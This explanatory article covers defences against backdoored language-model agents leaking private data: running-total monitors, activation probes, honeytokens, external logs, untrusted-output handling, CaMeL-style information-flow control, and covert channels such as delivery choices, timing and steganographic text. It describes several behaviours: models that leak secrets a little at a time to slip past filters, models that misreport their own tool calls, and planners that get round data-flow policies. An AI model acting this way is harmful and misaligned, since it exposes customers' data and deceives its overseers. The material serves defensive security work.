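An output filter can compare text with a list of known secrets or look for strings that resemble passwords and keys. This takes little computation and catches exact copies, but it can miss the same information in another form. For example, a summary of a confidential memo can reveal everything important in it without repeating a sentence. In principle, information can also be hidden in text without leaving any statistical trace.

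A model can also leak a secret a little at a time, so that no single reply contains enough of it for a filter to match. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) tested defenses against this on 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each. A filter that looked for exact matches caught none of the leaks, and a safety model that judged each turn separately caught 12%. A monitor that kept a running total of how much each conversation seemed to have revealed caught 90% and blocked no harmless conversations.

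The running total is promising, but the test was small and the researchers wrote the conversations themselves. The monitor missed leaks in conversations that ended before the total reached the limit, and an attacker could reset the total by starting a new conversation. The monitor also didn't check tool call inputs, so it would have missed the upload in *SilentCall*.

The researchers had more success with a probe that read a model's internal activations before it wrote anything. On a model with 7 billion weights, the probe separated attempts to steal credentials from harmless prompts almost perfectly, even when the credentials would have appeared in a changed form. However, the study assumed that attackers could only insert text, not modify the weights. Planting a backdoor in the weights modifies them, so the probe might do worse against one.

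### Decoy secrets

A decoy secret, or honeytoken, is a fake password, key or record that has no legitimate use. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), Lance Spitzner formalised the idea and listed four kinds: user accounts, files, database records and credentials. A company can put a fake password where its agent will read it and set an alert for any attempt to log in with it.

Nobody has an honest reason to use a decoy, so a single alert is strong evidence of a leak. *Optional Traps* (2026) makes the same point about decoy computer systems, where any interaction is suspect. Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem, because a million harmless outputs shouldn't cause anyone to try a fake password. A decoy can also reveal a leak if it left in a form no filter would recognise, as long as the thief recovers and uses it.

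Chauhan and Revankar give a simple formula for a thief who sees several credentials, can't tell which are real and picks one at random:

```
chance of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)
```

Here m is the number of real credentials, k is the number of decoys, and β is the chance of missing a decoy that has leaked. With one real credential, nine decoys and a β of 1%, the chance of detection is about 89%. That chance falls towards zero if something in the text reveals which credential is real. In the prototype, the real credentials stayed in the software that runs the tools and only decoys appeared in the text that the model read, so a backdoored model would have no real credentials to copy from its context.

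A company can also scan the model's output for its own decoys, which could stop a leak before it reaches anyone. In the same study, scanning caught 30% of single-message attacks with no false alarms, but only 6% of the slow leaks.

An alert from outside always comes after the leak, possibly months after, when the thief tries the password. The company can still change the real credentials that were stored alongside the decoy. The absence of an alert is weak evidence that nothing leaked, because a thief who wants customers' conversations may never try a password. An alert also doesn't prove that the model was responsible, since someone could have copied the same file from a stolen laptop. If each agent has its own decoy that appears nowhere else, the company can at least tell which agent's data leaked.

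### Logs outside the model's control

A model's own account of its actions is unreliable, because the model can leave out tool calls it made and report others it never made. Records produced by an agent can also look normal when something has gone wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that reads only such records. The monitor raised an alarm on 3.2% of 374 tasks when the researchers altered tool calls but kept them valid, and on 3.5% of the same tasks when they altered nothing.

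The client or the network should record each call, with its complete inputs, destination and time. The log should be on a system that the agent can't write to, because an agent that can run commands may be able to delete files on its own machine. Recording system calls also helps, since a log of tool calls may show only that the agent ran a script.

Logs are mainly useful after a leak. Abbasi and colleagues treat reviewing recorded sessions as an audit, which succeeds by identifying a hijacked session afterwards rather than by preventing the action. Investigators can use the log to work out what data leaked, where it went and whom they have to notify. They can also look for the trigger by checking what the leaking sessions have in common. With the backdoor in *SilentCall*, every session with an upload would probably have had the same year in its system message, making the year an obvious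 candidate.

A log can't prove that nothing leaked. It may contain a transformed secret that nobody recognises, and it won't show what happened after an employee pasted a reply into an email on another system. Even when it shows the address that data was sent to, it doesn't show who read it.

To find out whether the weights caused the leak, investigators need a record of everything the model read and what it did. They can then give the same text to a trusted copy of the model several times, without connecting it to real tools. If the trusted copy makes the same tool call, the text is probably the cause. If only the suspect copy makes it, the weights are the more likely cause. This record also contains the private data the company is trying to protect, so it needs at least as much protection as the original files.

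## Why software must treat model output as untrusted

Monitoring often reveals a leak only after the data has gone. A client can prevent many leaks by refusing any action that its own rules don't allow, whatever the model writes. The argument for building clients this way has four premises:

1. Nobody can currently rule out a backdoor in a large language model. Clean tests may have missed the trigger, and no known way of inspecting the weights finds every kind of backdoor.
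2. A backdoored model may output any string that its format permits, including a valid request to send private data to a stranger.
3. The model can't send anything by itself. The client has the passwords, the network connection and the access to files.
4. A client that carries out whatever the model writes therefore lends those powers to whoever shaped the weights.

An adversary may have chosen the model's output, so the client should treat it as untrusted input, and check and restrict it before acting on it. The client can still use the output, but permission for an action has to come from somewhere other than the model, such as a rule the developer wrote.

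Software should check model output even if backdoors are rare, because prompt injection and ordinary mistakes can lead a clean model to write the same harmful output, and the same checks apply to all three. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security groups, treats the model as an untrusted component without assuming or ruling out a backdoor in the weights. The paper compares the model to a program running on a computer. An operating system can stop a program from reading another user's files without knowing whether the program is malicious.

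### The older rule about user input

Web developers learned long ago not to trust what visitors type. If a website builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's text, the visitor can write part of the command. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the database a command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text only as a value, so the website doesn't need to work out which visitors are honest.

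OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, applies the same rule to language models. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to "treat the model as any other user" and to validate its responses before passing them to other functions. It warns against putting unchecked output into system commands, web pages, database queries, file paths or email templates. It recommends measures such as parameterised queries and output encoding, which converts special characters so that a browser displays markup as text instead of acting on it.

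OWASP advises treating model output as untrusted because a prompt can control what a model writes, so software that trusts the output gives users indirect access to its functions. *Insecure output handling*, from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, gives the same warning. The reasoning also applies to backdoors, but in that case whoever altered the weights gains the access.

These remedies work better on a model's output than on its input. *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), by the testing company Respan, explains that a database can separate commands from values and a browser can separate markup from text, but a model receives everything as one stream of tokens. Developers therefore can't reliably control what influences a model, but they can usually control how the next program interprets its output.

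OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks in August. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, while excessive agency rose from sixth to third. According to Respan, a community vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and 6,639 classified incidents for the rest. The lower rank of improper output handling doesn't mean that unchecked output has become safe, because the ranking shows only relative priority.

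Preventing data leaks requires limiting both how software uses a model's output and what the model is allowed to do. Encoding and parameterised queries stop output from being run as a command, but a correctly encoded email can still contain a customer's card number. A model has excessive agency when it has more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. Respan summarises OWASP's advice as giving each operation only the permissions it needs and having fixed rules recheck every privileged call just before the client carries it out.

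### Trusted suppliers, signed files and second models

A company needs these checks even if it trusts the model's supplier. Trust is a good reason to prefer one model over another, since a trustworthy supplier is less likely to plant a backdoor deliberately. But an honest supplier can train on poisoned web pages without knowing it, and an intruder can alter the weights before release. Even if the weights are clean, the model may follow hostile instructions in an email.

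A model file can have a valid signature and still contain a backdoor if the backdoor was already there when the publisher signed it. The signature proves the file's origin and integrity, but not that the model behaves harmlessly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about signed documentation and code changes, and warns that authentication must not automatically confer trust.

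Signatures are still worth checking. Respan notes that a model's documentation may describe where the model came from but can't guarantee it. A valid signature also narrows an investigation because it rules out changes made after signing, unless someone stole the key.

Another suggestion is to have a second model check the output of the first. This can catch leaks that a fixed rule would allow, such as a confidential summary in an email to an approved address. But an adversary may have chosen the text to mislead the second model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers developed separate attacks against a model and its guard, then combined them to get past both. The second model's weights may also contain a backdoor, and if both models derive from the same base, it may be the same backdoor.

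Nobody can state exactly what a second model will allow, so nobody can prove that it will block a particular action. A rule that a tool may email only the address on the customer's account is much easier to verify. Developers can also tighten such a rule without accidentally permitting something it used to block, whereas retraining a model can change its decisions in either direction. A second model is a useful additional check, but the client should not rely on it for permission to send data.

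### Controls for each channel

The right control depends on what the client does with the output:

| Channel | What the client might do automatically | Main control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered markup and links | Load an image or run a script from an address in the reply | Encode the output, and load images only from approved sites | An approved site may forward the request, or a user may click a link |
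| Tool calls | Carry out the call with the company's own credentials | Give each tool few permissions, fix its destinations and check every field | A permitted field may contain private data |
| Generated code | Run the code on a machine that holds secrets | Run it in an isolated environment with no secrets or network access | The code may have a flaw that matters only after someone deploys it elsewhere |
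| Structured data | Put a value into a database query or file path | Use parameterised queries and short lists of permitted values | A valid value may be false or may encode a secret |
| Text sent to other people | Email or publish the text | Limit the recipients and the data available to the model | Ordinary prose may hide a secret, or a recipient may forward it |

The controls in the table work only if the client applies them to every action, a principle known in computer security as complete mediation. A developer who checks the email tool but lets the model run any command hasn't restricted email, because a command can also send email. Network restrictions must cover every outbound path, including image requests, address lookups by apparently harmless commands, and internal services that download software.

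*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on AI agents and finds that all of them involved a failure to control the flow of information. The client must also withstand hostile output. Permission rules offer little protection if a malformed tool call can change them or crash the program that checks them.

### A support assistant that can send email

Suppose a shop with 50,000 customers builds a support assistant on a downloaded model. The assistant can read customer records and send email. A customer asks about a late parcel in words that happen to match a backdoor's trigger, and the model writes two tool calls, one to fetch every customer record and one to email the records to an outside address. If the shop's software carried out both calls, it would leak all 50,000 records.

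A more careful client identifies the customer from their login, not from a customer number supplied by the model, and gives the model only that person's name, address and orders. The request for every record therefore fails, but the model can still try to leak the one record it has.

The restriction on recipients stops the leak. The shop's email tool has no recipient field, and the client always uses the address on the customer's account. The model's call includes an outside address, so the client rejects the call. This works even if nobody knows that the model has a backdoor or recognises the data in the message. However, the assistant must not be able to change the address on the account, so customers should have to confirm any change themselves on a separate page.

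The client would next have checked the message with ordinary code outside the model, which can convert each email to plain text, remove links to other websites and limit the number of emails per conversation. In this case there is no email left to check. But if the model had written to the right customer and put private data in the address of an image, as in EchoLeak, the recipient rule would have allowed the email. Converting it to plain text would have stopped the customer's mail program from requesting the image.

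The last safeguard is human approval. Without the recipient rule, an employee might still have noticed the outside address if the approval screen had shown the real recipient and the full message. The screen must not rely on the model's description of the email, because the model may leave something out. Claude Code users approved more than nine in ten requests, so the shop should require approval only for rare and serious actions, such as sending an attachment.

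None of the email controls would help if the attacker were a customer who read the secret in the assistant's reply. The shop should therefore keep secrets out of the system prompt and keep private conversations out of the training data of any model the public can query.

### How CaMeL tracks data

Fixed recipients suit a support assistant because it always writes to the same person. A general office assistant may need to email anyone, so its client needs rules that depend on what the email contains. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced one of the best-known designs of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025 to defend agents against prompt injection.

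*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which one model, the planner, sees the user's request but not the emails or web pages needed to carry it out. The planner writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A separate quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values, such as a name or a summary, but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

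The interpreter also keeps labels on each value that record its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written by a developer examines these labels and allows or denies the call. For a customer record, this might work as follows:

```
record  = read_customer()              readers: shop, customer
summary = quarantined_model(record)    readers: shop, customer
send_email(outsider, summary)          denied: outsider is not a reader
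```

The summary has the same permitted readers as the record because it was derived from it. The interpreter doesn't have to detect private information in the text, so rewording a secret doesn't get it past the policy, though it might get it past an output filter.

### If the planner has the backdoor

CaMeL's separation of the two models assumes that the planner won't write a malicious plan. If the planner has a backdoor and the user's request contains the trigger, the plan may include a leak, which the interpreter would then carry out. Separation still helps if the trigger appears only in an email or web page, because the planner never reads that content. The quarantined model might read the trigger, but it could only return a corrupted value.

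Rules about where a value came from can also fail if the planner has a backdoor. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL that checks plans before they run, treats any fixed text in a plan as trusted. This makes sense against prompt injection, since the planner's input is all trusted text. But if a backdoored planner writes an attacker's address into the plan, the address counts as trusted, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient would allow an email to it.

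Rules about who may read a value should still work if the model has a backdoor, as long as the labels come from the client's tools and the plan can't change them. For example, the rules would bar an outsider from reading a customer's record, no matter who wrote the outsider's address.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) introduces a small programming language for agents. Every value in the language has a label, and everything calculated from a secret value inherits its label. The paper proves that secret inputs can't affect public outputs, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof, which a computer has checked, treats the model as any rule that assigns probabilities to responses, so it covers a backdoored model as well as a clean one.

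The language also has an override called "endorse", which marks untrusted data as trusted. Some tasks need it, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. A backdoored planner could use the override at any point, for example to pay an account listed in a malicious document. But another theorem shows that the override can't make secret data public. Garby and colleagues conclude that, without the override, even a fully compromised model's plan has no authority beyond that of the trusted tools.

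These guarantees depend on developers labelling private data correctly and putting a check in every tool that can send it. *SPA* (2026), a study of data-flow controls for agents, notes that designs with a separate policy for each tool are only as reliable as those policies. A tool with a missing or incorrect policy could leak data even if the interpreter works correctly.

The user's request is harder to protect because the planner has to read it. In the language of Garby and colleagues, unlabelled data counts as public. If someone types their medical history and the client doesn't label it secret, a backdoored planner could copy it into a web search. Labelling the request secret would prevent this, but the plan would then depend on secret data, so the agent couldn't make any public web searches.

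CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps in its tracking. The first is that CaMeL raises a variable's label only if the plan changes the variable. A plan could leave a variable unchanged only when an account balance is high, and the unchanged variable would then reveal the high balance while keeping its public label. The second is that a policy may block or allow a plan depending on a secret, and CaMeL retries failed plans outside the part of the system that tracks data. Repeated attempts could then reveal the secret one bit at a time. These gaps matter more if the weights are suspect, because a backdoored planner would be more likely than a normal one to write such plans.

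### Measured security

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent gives work to others. They ran 949 tasks containing prompt injections on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it.

The remaining attacks all exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, the researchers planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first two agents treated it as untrusted data, but one of them included it in a message to a third agent, which took the message as an instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers then developed a version of CaMeL that sends instructions and data between agents separately. No attack on the 949 tasks succeeded against this version with any of the models.

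These figures are weak evidence about defending against backdoors, because the researchers turned off the policies that check labels. They measured only the benefit of separating the planner from untrusted text, and a backdoored planner can defeat that separation. In a banking test, Garby and colleagues found that writing the plan first was generally enough to resist 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack. A company that suspects its planner has a backdoor can't rely on that protection and has to rely on the policies instead. None of these studies tested a planner with a backdoor.

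### What the restrictions cost

Restrictions can make an agent much less useful. Garby and colleagues gave CaMeL 16 banking tasks, three times each, with no attacks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% of them with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. The estimates are uncertain by about 25 percentage points either way because there were few tasks, but a second model showed a similar drop, from 70.8% to 37.5%.

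Separating the models also reduces the number of tasks completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL, even without policies, lowered the completion rate on a set of multi-step professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that better planners can work around some of the restrictions. There is no comparable evidence that better planners would lose fewer tasks to the policies, which can block a task however well the model plans it.

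Other designs did better. The agent that Garby and colleagues built in their own language completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its rules. However, it used only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planner could use the override. With a different model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing the override reduced task completion from 75% to 62.5%. *APPA* (2026), another study of data-flow controls, reports that its agents kept 64.2% to 91% of their usefulness, with no successful attack in 1,320 protected sessions. By the rule of three, the true success rate of those attacks could still be as high as about 0.23%.

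Some of the lost tasks would be dangerous to allow. Garby and colleagues cite a similar system whose developers observed that many benchmark tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". Some failures have nothing to do with security. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on 97 ordinary tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner, it completed 49. In 22 of the 48 failures, the plan didn't do what the user wanted. Most of the other failures were blocked actions.

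The objection that restrictions make products less useful is therefore strongest for general assistants, which have to read private data and send messages to almost anyone. It is weak for products with a narrow purpose. The shop, for example, loses nothing by preventing its support assistant from emailing strangers. A company that needs a general assistant can deny it access to the most sensitive records and accept fewer restrictions on the rest.

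### What a permitted choice can reveal

Even strict rules leave the model some choices, and each choice can carry information. Suppose a shop's AI assistant can pick one of eight delivery options, and someone at the delivery company can see which one it picked. A choice among n values carries at most log₂ n bits, so a backdoored model could reveal up to three bits of a secret with each choice. Every choice would still look valid to the client.

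```
one choice among 8:       log₂ 8 = 3 bits
16-digit card number:     log₂ 10^16 ≈ 53 bits
choices needed:           53 / 3, rounded up = 18
```

Eighteen deliveries could therefore reveal a whole card number, which is the most that the options themselves could reveal. The attacker would have to know the code and see every choice in the right order, and the model would need to have the card number each time.

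If the assistant could place an order in any minute of an hour, the timing could reveal up to another 5.9 bits, almost twice as much as the delivery option. Respan lists timing and output length among the channels that OWASP's 2026 guidance covers. The client can close the timing channel by placing orders on a fixed schedule, though this adds some delay.

Free text can hide far more data than a choice from a list of options. An email of a few hundred words involves hundreds of word choices, and the ordinary-looking texts in TrojanStego each hid 32 bits. No format check can remove this capacity and still let the model write a useful message, so who receives the message and what information the model had when writing it matter more than the format.

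The shop can lower the limit on how much data the model can leak through its choice of delivery method by offering fewer options or having ordinary code make the choice. It can also keep card numbers out of the model's context. A model that receives only a parcel's size and destination can't encode a card number in its choice, unless its weights contain the number from training.
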